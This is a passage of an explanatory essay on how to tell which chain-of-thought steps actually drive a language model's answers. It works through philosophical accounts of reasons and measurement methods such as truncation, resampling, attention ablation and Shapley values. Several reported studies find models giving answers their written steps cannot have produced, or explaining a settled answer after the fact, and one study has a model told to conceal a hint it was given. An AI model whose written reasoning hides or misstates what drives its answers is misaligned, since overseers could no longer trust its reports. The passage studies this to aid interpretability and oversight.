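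Pavese distinguishes input bases for a conclusion from structural bases. When a doubling machine turns 4 spins of one wheel into 8 spins of another, the 4 spins are an input basis for the result, and the machine's doubling structure is a structural basis. In reasoning, beliefs in the premises are input bases, and the presupposition that the premises support the conclusion is a structural basis. In Pavese's explanation, Carroll's regress arises because turning this presupposition into a premise only starts a new piece of reasoning, with a new structural basis. A reasoner can be fully aware of the presupposition.

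The argument depends on the taking condition, which some philosophers reject. McHugh and Way propose instead that reasoning is a process whose function is to arrive at fitting attitudes. Pavese replies that this does not explain why reasoning can serve that function when a mere association of thoughts cannot.

If Pavese is right, any finite list of premises will leave out something the agent takes for granted when it concludes "A is too late". But the omitted presupposition concerns only that inference. A defender can treat it as part of the link between premises and conclusion, not as another premise, so it is not a clear case of a reason that works across steps.

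Other assumptions in the valve order do affect several steps. For example, the agent might assume that the suppliers' dates are arrival dates, not dispatch dates. By Pavese's distinction, this is a background premise, and one can add it to every link that depends on it.

### The larger action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes a group of theories that locate reasons in the structure of actions instead of in mental states. In an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man moves his arm up and down, and by doing so he operates a pump, sends water to a house, poisons the people inside and brings about a change of regime. If someone keeps asking him why, each answer describes the same activity more broadly.

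Michael Thompson calls an explanation of this kind a naive rationalization. If someone asks why you are chopping nuts and you answer "I'm making a salad", you explain one action as part of another that is still under way. You could also answer "I want to make a salad". Thompson argues that "I want to" indicates how far along the larger action is, and leaves open that you may not even have started planning it, rather than naming a mental state that causes the chopping. Zheng adds, in *A New Kind of Action Explanation and The Life of Complex Action*, that one part of a complex action may explain another part, which Thompson's focus on parts and wholes leaves out.

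Every step of the agent's reasoning about the valves is part of placing an order, which explains why it checked A's date, why it went on to B and why it stopped. A record of the links would show what the agent inferred from the dates, but not that it was placing an order.

The most obvious reply is that a larger action involves an intention, which can be a premise. This returns to the dispute between Broome and Kauppinen about Paris. The reply works for steps whose purpose the agent could state, such as "I am placing an order, and for that I need a supplier, so I'll compare suppliers".

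The decision to stop reasoning poses more difficulty. Candace Vogler, another of these theorists, treats an action as a series of steps towards a point at which it is finished. Chopping nuts is rational while you are making a salad, but not once the salad is made. Reasoning also has to finish. Kauppinen notes that further thought soon brings diminishing returns, so a reasoner must somehow register that they have considered enough, though they need not form a belief about it. A defender could add the premise "I have considered enough". But if the agent had to infer this premise, they would first have to consider whether they had enough grounds for it, which would again raise the question of whether they had considered enough.

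Vogler does not claim that the larger action is a cause. For Vogler, questions about rationality are not about the thoughts that led to a decision. Predicting what an agent will do next therefore requires the further assumption that the action under way affects its later steps.

### Weak considerations that decide together

Schroeder adopts the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea that what we ought to do depends on the collective weight of all our reasons. Many of those reasons may be too weak to mention. Schroeder imagines God listing everything that could be said for and against an action, including its remotest possible consequences. The list might be infinite, and people can think about only a few items, so it makes sense to focus on the weightiest. When we say something is a reason, we usually mean it is a fairly weighty one.

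Suppose there were a fourth supplier, D, which was certified and matched B on price and delivery date. B might have several small advantages over D, such as a slightly simpler returns policy, a clearer catalogue and a slightly longer warranty. None of these would settle the order alone, but together they might. A record of the links would probably leave these advantages out. If it did include "B has a clearer catalogue, so order from B", the inference would look very weak.

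The defender can put all the small advantages into a single link that ends with "so, on balance, B". Kauppinen objects that a rule permitting a conclusion from a whole set of premises does not show what each premise contributes. Since adding a premise can reverse the conclusion, every possible combination of premises would need its own rule. A single rule for adding up the weights would avoid this, at least where the weights do not affect one another.

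Such a rule fits an agent that has all the considerations before it when it decides. Kauppinen holds that people weigh considerations while they are still searching for more. If a slight leaning towards B makes the agent look for more information about B, an early consideration can influence the order by affecting what the agent learns later. A list of premises made at the end would include what the search found but not what directed it.

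### What to look for in an experiment

None of these philosophical accounts makes predictions about language models. The predictions below are inferences from them, not findings, and assume that researchers can run the valve order many times with different instructions and steps.

If the supplier rule works as a filter, C should appear in the agent's reasoning when the instructions omit the rule and disappear when they include it. The agent need not mention the rule. A lower price should not bring C back, but an emergency might, such as B running out of valves. The consideration model predicts much the same. On the motivational model, the agent might discuss C's price and still order from B. On the reconsideration model, it might compare B and C before deciding, but it should not compare them again when it later receives ordinary news in C's favour.

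If a goal guides an agent's reasoning across several steps, the agent should restate it after it is deleted. Suppose someone deletes "The valves are needed by Friday" and has the agent continue from there. If the sentence mattered only as a premise for rejecting A, the agent could carry on without it. If the deadline guides the whole search, the agent should soon mention it again, perhaps in other words. This would not show that the deleted sentence had influenced the order. The deadline is also in the prompt, so testing whether it affects the choice would require changing it there as well.

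Dancy's conditions should change the effects of other facts. Let p(date, reliability) be the share of runs in which the agent orders from B. The relevant quantity is the difference between two effects of B's delivery date:

[p(Thursday, reliable) − p(Monday, reliable)] − [p(Thursday, unreliable) − p(Monday, unreliable)]

If reliability determines how much the date counts, this should be well above zero. But we would see the same result if the agent used the single premise "B promises delivery on Thursday and keeps its promises". So the experiment could show that reliability matters without settling the dispute between Dancy and Crisp.

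Weak considerations should each have a small effect, but a large effect together. Suppose the agent starts out equally likely to choose B or D, and each small advantage of B adds 0.2 to the log-odds of choosing B, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing B. One advantage raises the probability from 50% to about 55%, and ten raise it to about 88%. Removing one of the ten lowers it only to about 86%, which an experimenter could easily mistake for no effect.

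The larger action should affect backtracking, which is when a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. If someone inserts a step that begins to argue for C, an agent whose task includes the supplier rule should backtrack more often than one whose task does not. The task should also affect when the agent stops, even when the facts and valid inferences about dates are the same. An agent asked to order valves can stop once it has found B, but an agent asked to list every supplier able to deliver by Friday should continue to C.

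Presuppositions have no distinctive sign. If the agent learns that the dates are dispatch dates, it should stop relying on them in the same way, but checking for that change tests only one background premise. Pavese's claim that some presupposition always remains is about the structure of reasoning, and no such experiment could settle it.

Several of these results could also come from a bias that is not a reason. For example, an agent that habitually takes the first acceptable supplier on the list could leave C out of its text. The company could test for this by certifying C and changing nothing else. An agent that had been following the rule should then begin to consider C, while an agent with the habit should still order from B.

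## How can a single step be tested?

The experiments sketched for the valve order all involve changing something and then observing what the agent does. Researchers have run many experiments of this kind on chains of thought, mostly with mathematics questions. Others have checked whether each step follows from the ones before it. Both methods require first deciding what counts as a step.

### Where to cut the text

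The smallest candidate for a step is the token, and a single token can matter a great deal. If the agent had written "not" before "within budget", it might have ordered from someone else. But few tokens express a thought by themselves, and a chain of reasoning contains many of them. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied chains averaging 4,208 tokens, or about 144 sentences.

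One argument for treating each sentence as a step is that sentences are more coherent than tokens and often match the steps a language model identifies when asked to divide up a chain of reasoning. Paragraphs are more likely to combine several steps.

Decomposition needs links, however, and a link is an inference from premises to a conclusion, not a stretch of text. For example, the conclusion "A is too late" follows from two premises, that the valves are needed by Friday and that A delivers on Monday. The agent wrote the first premise in step 1, but the second appears only in the list of suppliers it received. Links also overlap, since the conclusion of one can be a premise of the next. A single sentence can contain more than one link, as in "A is too late and C is uncertified, so I'll order from B".

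Linking the sentences in a chain of reasoning requires deciding which earlier sentences each one uses. Bogdan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o list these for each sentence. These lists record the links as a reader sees them, but the model that wrote the chain may have drawn on other sentences.

### Checking whether a step follows

Links are easiest to check in questions so simple that a program can translate every sentence into formal logic. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built a set of such questions called PrOntoQA. Each question gives some facts about categories and asks whether a statement is true. In one example, Fae is a cat, every cat is a carnivore and no carnivore is herbivorous, and the model has to decide whether the statement "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. Many questions use invented words such as "wumpus" so the model cannot answer from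 general knowledge.

The program tried to prove each sentence in the model's chain from what came before it. It recorded whether the step was valid, whether it skipped any inferences and whether it belonged to the correct proof. The facts about Fae also include that carnivores are mammals, so "Fae is a mammal" follows from "Fae is a carnivore". This step is valid, but it does not help to show that Fae is not herbivorous. Saparov and He call such a step misleading.

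One study tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT, OpenAI models that are now several generations old. On questions that used invented words and required five inferences, 93.2% of the best model's steps were valid by the strictest standard, and 5.9% were invalid. Yet when these questions listed the facts in the reverse order of the proof, the model did no better than chance. In its failed proofs, the first departure from the correct proof was far more often a valid but misleading step than an invalid one. The model made single deductions well but chose badly when several valid steps were available.

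Later models plan proofs much better, but the result has a lesson for decomposition that applies to any model. "Fae is a mammal" and "Fae is not herbivorous" are both valid next steps, so validity cannot explain why a model writes one rather than the other. The same is true of the valve order, where "C delivers on Wednesday, so C is in time" would have been as valid as any step the agent wrote.

### Language models as judges

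Most chains of thought are too varied for a program to parse, so researchers often ask another language model to judge the steps. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested how well such judges do. They started with 450 solutions to mathematics problems whose steps human annotators had all marked as correct and useful. A language model then rewrote one step in each solution so that it no longer followed, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". Mittal and Arike call the property they test causality, but they define it as whether each step logically follows from the earlier ones, which is link validity.

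In the first test, each judge saw one step with the steps before it and decided whether it followed from them. In the second, the judge saw the whole solution and had to find the bad step. Both tests also included the original solutions to measure how often the judges raised false alarms.

| Judge | Bad step caught | Good step flagged | Bad step located exactly | Sound solution flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
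| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most bad steps, but it also flagged nearly three in ten good ones. All three judges did much worse with whole solutions. Even o4-mini, the best of them, reported an error in 40% of the solutions that had none. A judge is therefore more useful for checking a particular step than for searching a long chain for a bad one.

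Mittal and Arike also tested whether judges notice missing steps. They deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps from the middle part of each solution and asked the judges to score its completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of those steps gone, the judges still gave average scores of about 2.9 to 3.3. The reference score was 2.17, though it came from GPT-4.1 with access to the missing steps and not from people. This weakness matters for the valve order because the agent's five steps are sound but omit the certification rule. Gaps in a mathematical solution are usually fairly definite, so a judge that overlooks them may well overlook an unstated rule about suppliers.

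Judges may also favour text that reads like their own. In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this bias by having the judge choose between two continuations of the same chain. They cut the chain after step i and have a model write a second continuation from that point with a deliberate fault, such as a skipped step or a wrong operation. The chain's score, F, is the share of comparisons in which the judge chooses the original continuation, averaged over cutting points and kinds of fault. Sun and colleagues multiply F by a second score, C, which measures how consistently and confidently the model judges that the chain leads to the correct answer.

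In one of their examples, the problem is to find the value of 1 raised to an enormous power. A reasoning chain reaches the right answer, 1, but includes the statement that any number raised to the power of 0 is 1. That is irrelevant because the power is not 0, and the chain gets a combined score of only 0.596. The same sentence also states that 1 raised to any power is 1, which settles the question. A test that uses whole sentences as its units would not separate the irrelevant statement from the one that settles the question.

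Sun and colleagues used the combined score to choose the best of several chains for each question. With GPT-4o-mini, the full version of the method correctly answered 86.6% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 78.7% for ordinary chains of thought. On easier school problems it did slightly worse, at 91.8% compared with 92.4%. Because the combined score includes a judgement about the answer, these figures do not show how much the quality of the links contributed. Sun and colleagues call F a measure of faithfulness within the chain, but a model that had decided on its answer in advance could still write a chain that scored well.

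### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the chain

To find out whether a step influences the answer, researchers have to change the chain and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several ways of doing this that are still used. Its main model had 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains averaged only four sentences.

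In the first method, truncation, the experimenter cuts the chain after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, and has the model answer immediately each time. If the model already gives the answer it would give after the full chain, the later sentences were not needed. The chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions.

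In the second method, another model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning so that it contains an error, and the original model continues from there. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model originally multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. After the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%. Because 6% was not among the choices, it picked 4.67%. The answer changed in the direction the mistake would predict, as the definition of a reason the model acts on requires. Across the eight sets, this method ranked the tasks in nearly the same order as truncation did.

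The third method is paraphrase. A model that has not seen the question rewords the beginning of the chain, and the original model continues from the new wording. Accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit of the chain probably did not come from information hidden in the choice of words. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the whole chain with rows of dots, to test whether the model used the extra length for calculations it did not write down. The dots did not improve its accuracy.

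A chain can influence answers without improving them. On a set of logic questions, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, but the chains influenced the answer more than in any other set except algebra. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after a chain of thought more often than the largest model did. Lanham and colleagues suspected that a more capable model can often answer without the chain and so relies on it less. These rates are a poor guide to reasoning models, which write far longer chains.

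Truncation is limited as a test of single steps because it removes everything after the cut. If the answer changes when the agent's chain stops after step 2, at least one of steps 3 to 5 mattered, but the test does not show which. Lanham and colleagues also point out that they had no separate way to observe the model's internal reasoning, so they could rule out some explanations of its answers but could not confirm that the chain gave the right one.

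### Measuring the fall in the answer's probability

A step can make an answer less likely without changing it. Suppose that altering one step lowers the probability that the agent orders from B from 99% to 70%. B is still the most likely order, so an experimenter who looks only at the most likely order would find no effect. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, therefore measure the fall in the logarithm of the answer's probability. Let q be the question, r the chain of thought, a the original answer and r⁽ⁱ⁾ the chain after a change to step i. The score for step i is

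sᵢ = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

A score of zero means the change made no difference to the answer's probability. In general, the change makes the original answer e^sᵢ times less likely, so a fall from 90% to 30% gives a score of log 3, or about 1.1.

Swaroop and colleagues alter a step by replacing it with an irrelevant fact from a collection of about 350,000. They choose a fact from the same general area as the step but otherwise as unlike it as possible. The model rewrites the fact in the style of the step, then writes the rest of the chain again.

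They applied the test to three small models that they had trained only to answer accurately. One of them, Mistral-7B, averaged 1.16 on school arithmetic problems, which means the original answer became about a third as likely. It averaged only 0.07 on yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. The other two models showed the same contrast.

One of the yes-or-no questions asks whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of fast dance music, at a funeral. A model wrote that the music is upbeat, that funerals are somber, that the two do not usually go together and that playing it would therefore be unusual. All four steps scored zero. Swaroop and colleagues infer that the model had settled on its answer beforehand and that the steps explained it after the fact. But the question includes the facts that funerals are somber and raves are not, so the model could have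 recovered any one of these facts after losing it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes its lack of results from altering single steps to this kind of redundancy, and *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found a lot of redundancy in a test on ten questions.

The result also depends on what happens to the later steps. In what Swaroop and colleagues call the static version of the test, the later steps stay unchanged. The last one may then still contain the answer, which would make a change to an earlier step look harmless. For Mistral-7B on the arithmetic problems, the static version gave an average of 1.10, close to the 1.16 for rewritten chains. Removing the step and everything after it gave 3.95.

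A step can get a high score without having been a reason for the answer. Swaroop and colleagues, who use the scores mainly to train models, discard those above 8 because the text that follows such a change is usually incoherent. If "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" replaced a step in the middle of the valve order, the agent might become confused and order nothing. The original step would then get a high score, whatever it had contributed. Similarly, the thought of letting go makes Davidson's climber lose his grip but is not his reason for letting go. An inserted fact is also off-policy, since the model would be very unlikely to write it at that point.

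### Going back and letting the model continue

Resampling uses only text that the model writes itself. The experimenter has the model regenerate its reasoning many times from the point just before a sentence. Bogdan and colleagues define the sentence's counterfactual importance by comparing the model's answers when it writes that sentence with its answers when it writes something different there.

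Suppose the agent's chain had contained the sentence "I'll only consider certified suppliers". An experimenter keeps that sentence and has the agent finish its reasoning 100 times. The agent orders from B in 90 runs and from C in 10. The experimenter then goes back to just before the sentence and runs the agent another 100 times. In 60 of these runs, the agent writes a sentence with much the same meaning, and 54 of the 60 end with an order from B. In the other 40, it writes something else, such as "I'll compare the prices", and orders from B in 20 runs and from C in 20.

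The relevant comparison is between the runs that have the sentence, where B gets 90% of the orders, and the 40 runs that lack anything like it, where B gets 50%. Bogdan and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, it is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

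If the experimenter used all 100 new runs, B's share would be 74% and the result would be only about 0.10, because the 60 runs in which the agent wrote the same thing again would hide most of the effect. Bogdan and colleagues remove such runs by converting sentences into vectors and keeping only replacements that differ enough from the original. They warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when few replacements remain, such as fewer than ten.

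The score does not show the direction of the effect. It would also be 0.51 if the sentence had raised C's share from 50% to 90%, an odd effect for a decision to consider only certified suppliers. The experimenter has to look at the orders themselves to decide whether the sentence expresses a reason the agent acts on. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) instead uses advantage, a reinforcement learning term for how much an action improves the expected result. Advantage can be negative, so it separates helpful steps from harmful ones. But the action favoured by a reason is not the same as the right answer to a question, and a step could be important because it led the agent to break the rule.

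### Thought anchors

Bogdan and colleagues applied resampling and two other methods to DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories. About a third were calculations, 15.5% were plans, and 14% expressed uncertainty or backtracked, as in "Wait, I made a mistake earlier".

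One study first cut the reasoning off at each sentence and forced the model to answer 100 times, and by this measure calculations mattered most. When the study resampled the reasoning instead, plans and expressions of uncertainty had greater counterfactual importance. This is probably because a calculation makes the answer available, but an earlier plan has often already determined that the model will do that calculation.

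One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has when written in binary. Each base-16 digit normally takes four binary digits, so the model was at first heading for 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 110, with no leading zero. The share of continuations that reached the right answer fell from sentence 6 onward, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. Cutting the reasoning off after sentence 13 and making the model answer there misses the sentence's importance, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

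Resampling can also measure the effect of one sentence on another. The experimenter compares how often a later sentence, or a very similar one, appears with and without the earlier one. In a problem about the page numbers of a book, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. Further on, a remark that the result seemed quite large raised the probability of several later sentences in which the model checked its work, by about 0.25 to 0.32.

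The second method uses the network's attention mechanism. Each layer has attention heads, units that each distribute attention differently. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences receiver heads. These attended mostly to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and little to calculations. When the experimenters switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads, its accuracy on a set of problems fell from 64% to 28% if they chose receiver heads, and to 37% if they chose other heads from the same layers.

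In the third method, the experimenters block all attention to one sentence and measure how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. This is meant to isolate direct effects, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. In the problem about binary digits, some of the strongest effects were between sentences far apart, which reading each sentence with its neighbours would not reveal. The decision in sentence 12 to recheck the answer of 20 affected sentence 43, which notes the conflict with 19, and sentence 66, which explains the error.

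The three methods agree only loosely. Receiver-head scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the effects found by resampling. Attention-blocking results had an average correlation of 0.20 with those effects, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Self-checks received a lot of attention but had fairly low counterfactual importance. Bogdan and colleagues note that a sentence's position in the chain affects its receiver-head score, and that blocking attention puts the model in a situation unlike any in its training. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) adds that blocking one sentence at a time measures the effect on the model's predictions at a later point, not on the sentence it actually wrote there, and that resampling takes a lot of compute.

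Results from other models give some support to the finding about planning and backtracking. Resampling showed a similar pattern in R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same ten problems. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used the attention method on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and found that many influential sentences concerned planning or reflection. However, all three models learned from chains written by DeepSeek-R1, which may partly explain the similarity. The strongest causal evidence also comes from mathematics problems that the models solve only some of the time, where a single sentence is most likely to change the result.

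### A reason stated once

These results support the case for decomposition. If the model writes down a plan that directs many later steps, resampling can find that reason in the text, even though a record of the links between those steps would leave it out. The model's decision in sentence 13 to convert the number to decimal directed its work through sentence 41. In the valve order, "I'll only consider certified suppliers" could keep C out of all the later steps in the same way. The influence also fits the content in these cases, since a decision to convert a number is followed by a conversion.

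This supports the method of reading steps more than it supports premise 1, which allows only premises of inferences to be reasons. The defender can say that the plan, "I'll convert the number to decimal", is a premise for the first line of the conversion, but the sums after that line would be just as valid without the plan. The plan explains why the model did those sums at all, and much of its measured importance comes from that.

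Resampling also works only on sentences the model wrote. The agent's five steps do not mention certification, so there is no sentence about it to resample.

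## What do single-step tests miss when steps back each other up?

A single-step test can miss a step's influence if another step in the chain has the same effect. Chains of thought repeat themselves often enough for this to matter. An agent that has written "C is uncertified, so it's out" may add a few lines later that this leaves A and B. If someone deletes either sentence, the other can still rule out C.

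### Either step or both

Suppose the chain for the valve order contains two extra steps, S and T. In one version, S is "The company's rule excludes C" and T is "C isn't an option". The agent orders from B with probability 0.9 if the chain contains at least one of these sentences and 0.1 if it contains neither.

In another version, S is "Only certified suppliers are allowed" and T is "C has no certificate". Neither sentence excludes C without the other, so the agent orders from B with probability 0.9 if both are present and 0.1 otherwise.

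| Steps left in the chain | Either step is enough | Both steps are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| S and T | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| S only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| T only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When either step is enough on its own, deleting just S or just T changes nothing, but deleting both lowers the probability by 0.8. A single-step test would wrongly suggest that neither step mattered. When both steps are necessary, deleting either one lowers the probability by 0.8. These two effects add up to 1.6, twice what the pair contributes.

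When a conclusion needs two steps together, single-step tests find both premises, although adding their separate effects overstates their combined effect. The tests fail when the agent states the same consideration twice, because either statement can support the conclusion without the other.

One remedy is to measure a step's contribution in more than one setting. The Shapley value, which comes from the mathematics of dividing a group's winnings among its members, adds the steps in every possible order and averages what each contributes when it arrives. Let v be the probability of an order from B with a given set of steps. With two steps there are two orders, so the value of S is

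½ [v(S) − v(none)] + ½ [v(ST) − v(T)]

If either step is enough, this is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0 = 0.4. If both are necessary, it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.4. T gets 0.4 as well in each case. Shapley values thus give credit to steps that back each other up, but they don't distinguish backup from joint necessity. The interaction term does:

v(ST) − v(S) − v(T) + v(none)

The interaction is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 if either step is enough, and 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = +0.8 if both are necessary. If each step added 0.4 regardless of the other, the interaction would be zero, and each step's Shapley value would still be 0.4.

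As with B's delivery date and reliability, a positive result doesn't show whether S and T are two premises of one link or whether one is a condition that changes how much the other counts.

The interaction also depends on whether it is measured in probability or log-odds. Suppose the agent orders from B half the time when neither step is present, and each step multiplies the odds of that order by nine. One step raises the probability to 0.9, and both raise it to about 0.99. The interaction is then about −0.31 in probability but zero in log-odds, because the second step multiplies the odds by as much as the first. A negative interaction in probability may only mean that the probability was already close to 1 and had little room to rise.

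### Shapley values on real chains

Leo Gao applied this method to OpenAI models in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* (2023). Gao first took GPT-4's correct solutions to school mathematics problems, changed one number by at most 3, removed the rest of the solution and had the model continue. A model that followed the altered chain should almost always have reached a wrong answer. GPT-4 still reached the right answer 68% of the time, and GPT-3.5 33%.

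The result was much the same for problems that GPT-4 solved only with a chain of thought. It still got 65% of these right after Gao altered a number in the chain, so although it needed a chain, it usually didn't need that particular number.

Gao noticed that a number in a chain often depends on several earlier numbers. If a model in effect takes a vote among three copies of a value, changing one copy has little effect, even though the model uses all three. Shapley values would give each copy a third of the credit. To estimate them, Gao replaced different combinations of numbers with underscores and measured how the probability of each later number changed.

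On one example solution, the more capable models spread the credit more widely among earlier numbers. The spread was roughly equivalent to an even split among 2.2 numbers for the weakest model and 3.1 for GPT-4. One example can't establish a trend, but if the pattern is general, single-step tests will miss more as models improve.

Exact Shapley values require testing every combination of steps. Five steps have 32 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. Gao notes that random sampling reduces the computation needed to estimate the values. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reduces computation by fitting a causal model instead. The number of passes through the network grows in proportion to the number of units, which is too few to test every pair separately.

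A reader of Gao's post objected that Shapley values assume steps can come in any order, whereas order matters in text. This is only partly right, because the calculation uses the different orders only to share credit, and the numbers keep their places in the text while others are blanked out. But some of the combinations are texts the model would hardly ever write, such as a conclusion with nothing leading up to it. Gao also warns that blanks may make the model behave unusually and that the credit may not match how information flows inside it.

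### Adding up information

Another approach measures how much information each step takes from earlier ones. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, start from the total

D = Σᵢ I(Aᵢ; A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁ | q) + I(Y; A₁, …, Aₙ | q)

Here q is the question, the A's are the steps and Y is the answer. The mutual information I(X; Z | q) is how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X when q is already known. Each term measures how much one step, or the answer, depends on the steps before it.

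Liu and colleagues then have a language model work out which earlier steps are enough to justify each step, with none to spare. They call this set the step's semantic support, written σ. For the answer, the dependence splits into two parts:

I(Y; A₁, …, Aₙ | q) = I(Y; σ(Y) | q) + I(Y; the other steps | q, σ(Y))

The first part is information from the support. The second is whatever the other steps add once the support is known. Liu and colleagues count this second part as unfaithful because the written reasoning doesn't account for it. In one test, they gave a model an answer, said that an expert endorsed it, and told the model not to mention this. On a set of mathematics problems, the unfaithful share of the answer's dependence rose from 3.1% to 5.0%.

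The split relies on the chain rule for mutual information. With two steps, and leaving out q, the rule is

I(Y; S, T) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; T | S) = I(Y; T) + I(Y; S | T)

Counting the steps in a different sequence doesn't change the total information, but it may change each step's share. Suppose S and T both report whether C is certified, C was equally likely to be certified or not, and its certification determines the order. Together, the two steps carry one bit of information about the order. Whichever step is counted first gets the whole bit, and the other gets zero because it adds nothing new.

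When steps are redundant, the credit goes to whichever comes first, but when they are jointly necessary, it can go to whichever comes last. Suppose S and T report the tosses of two separate fair coins, and Y is "yes" if the tosses match. Neither report alone helps predict Y, but together they determine it. If S comes first, it gets zero credit and T gets the whole bit.

Liu and colleagues start with the support. When either of two steps would suffice, their definition allows either as the support, but the graph of the reasoning records only one. If it records "The company's rule excludes C", then "C isn't an option" may have no path to the answer, and any dependence involved in writing that second sentence would count as inefficient. If the graph recorded the second sentence instead, the same could happen to the first.

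This isn't an error in the total, because the scores describe how each step depends on what precedes it. But it would be an error to read the graph as a list of the steps that influenced the action. Three models drew similar graphs for the same chains, agreeing on more than 90% of the connections by one standard measure. The graphs are therefore fairly reproducible, but all three models could pick one of two sufficient steps while the model that wrote the chain relied on the other.

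In the same study, Liu and colleagues removed, all at once, every step with no path to the answer and had the models answer again. In eight of ten combinations of model and dataset, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point. Removing the steps together gives better evidence that they were dispensable than removing them one at a time, because they could no longer back each other up. But the remaining steps could still have made up for their absence.

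### Two copies of the same number

Kang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy when OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B added three-digit numbers. Their paper is a conference submission and Kang's master's project. They chose a task the model might manage without written steps, so that whether it used them would be an open question.

Kang and colleagues wrote 256 chains in a fixed format based on the model's own, varying only the numbers. For 111 + 435, the chain splits 435 into hundreds, tens and units, adds these in turn (111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546), and then states the sum twice. They changed a number in one step and recorded what the model wrote next. If they changed "511 + 30" to "611 + 30", a model that relied on the altered number would write 641.

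Averaged over five steps, the model produced the matching altered number 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise wrote the original.

These percentages count only the model's most probable output. Within a single run, the model often split its probability between the altered and the original number. Kang and colleagues conclude that a step is usually partly a cause of what follows and partly a justification, in proportions that vary from sum to sum.

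The number 511 appears twice, first as the result of one sum and then as the start of the next. Changing only the first 511 made the model write the matching altered number instead of 541 in 9.4% of cases. Changing only the second did so in 21.1% of cases, and changing both did so in every case.

The calculation from the valve example also works with these figures. Let v be the probability that the model does not follow the alteration. With both copies intact, v is 1, since there is no alteration to follow. It is 0.789 with only the first copy intact, 0.906 with only the second, and 0 with neither. The interaction is 1 − 0.789 − 0.906 + 0 ≈ −0.70, which indicates strong backup. The Shapley values are about 0.44 for the first copy and 0.56 for the second, far above the drops in v of 0.094 and 0.211 from altering each copy alone.

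The same pattern is clearer at the end of the chain. When Kang and colleagues changed only the last statement of the sum, the model always gave the user the original answer. When they changed both statements, it gave the altered answer 99.2% of the time.

The two copies of 511 aren't the whole explanation, though. When they differed, the model seemed mostly to rely on neither. After testing further combinations of changes, Kang and colleagues suspected that the model went back to the numbers in the question. If so, the mismatch itself may have changed how the model calculated.

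### What the model wrote after an error

In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning after the altered step. Two people labelled 60 of these continuations by hand, and a language model labelled all 3,072.

| What the model did | Labelled by hand | Labelled by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Followed the error to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
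| Added an unusual step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Carried on with the error, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In the last category, one chain for 148 + 753 reached 601 and then gave the correct sum, 901, which the written steps can't have produced. Kang and colleagues also treat the unusual steps as justification of an answer the model already had. In their example, the planted error makes the model begin 252 + 175 as 252 + 500, and it continues with "− 325". This is weaker evidence, because the model could have found 325 by subtracting the question's 175 from 500, without knowing the final sum.

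A correction doesn't show why the model made it. The model may have checked the sum and found the mistake, or it may have already had an answer and made the correction because the chain was no longer leading to it. The hand-labelled sample is also small, with continuations from only five addition problems.

The corrections matter for tests that look only at the final answer, as one of Lanham and colleagues' methods does. A model that follows an error to a wrong answer seems to be using its chain, but a model that finds and fixes the error may be using it too. Such a test would count only the first model as using its chain. Kang and colleagues add that either kind of continuation shows how the model reasons after an error, which may differ from how it would have reasoned without one.

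### When the test changes the mechanism

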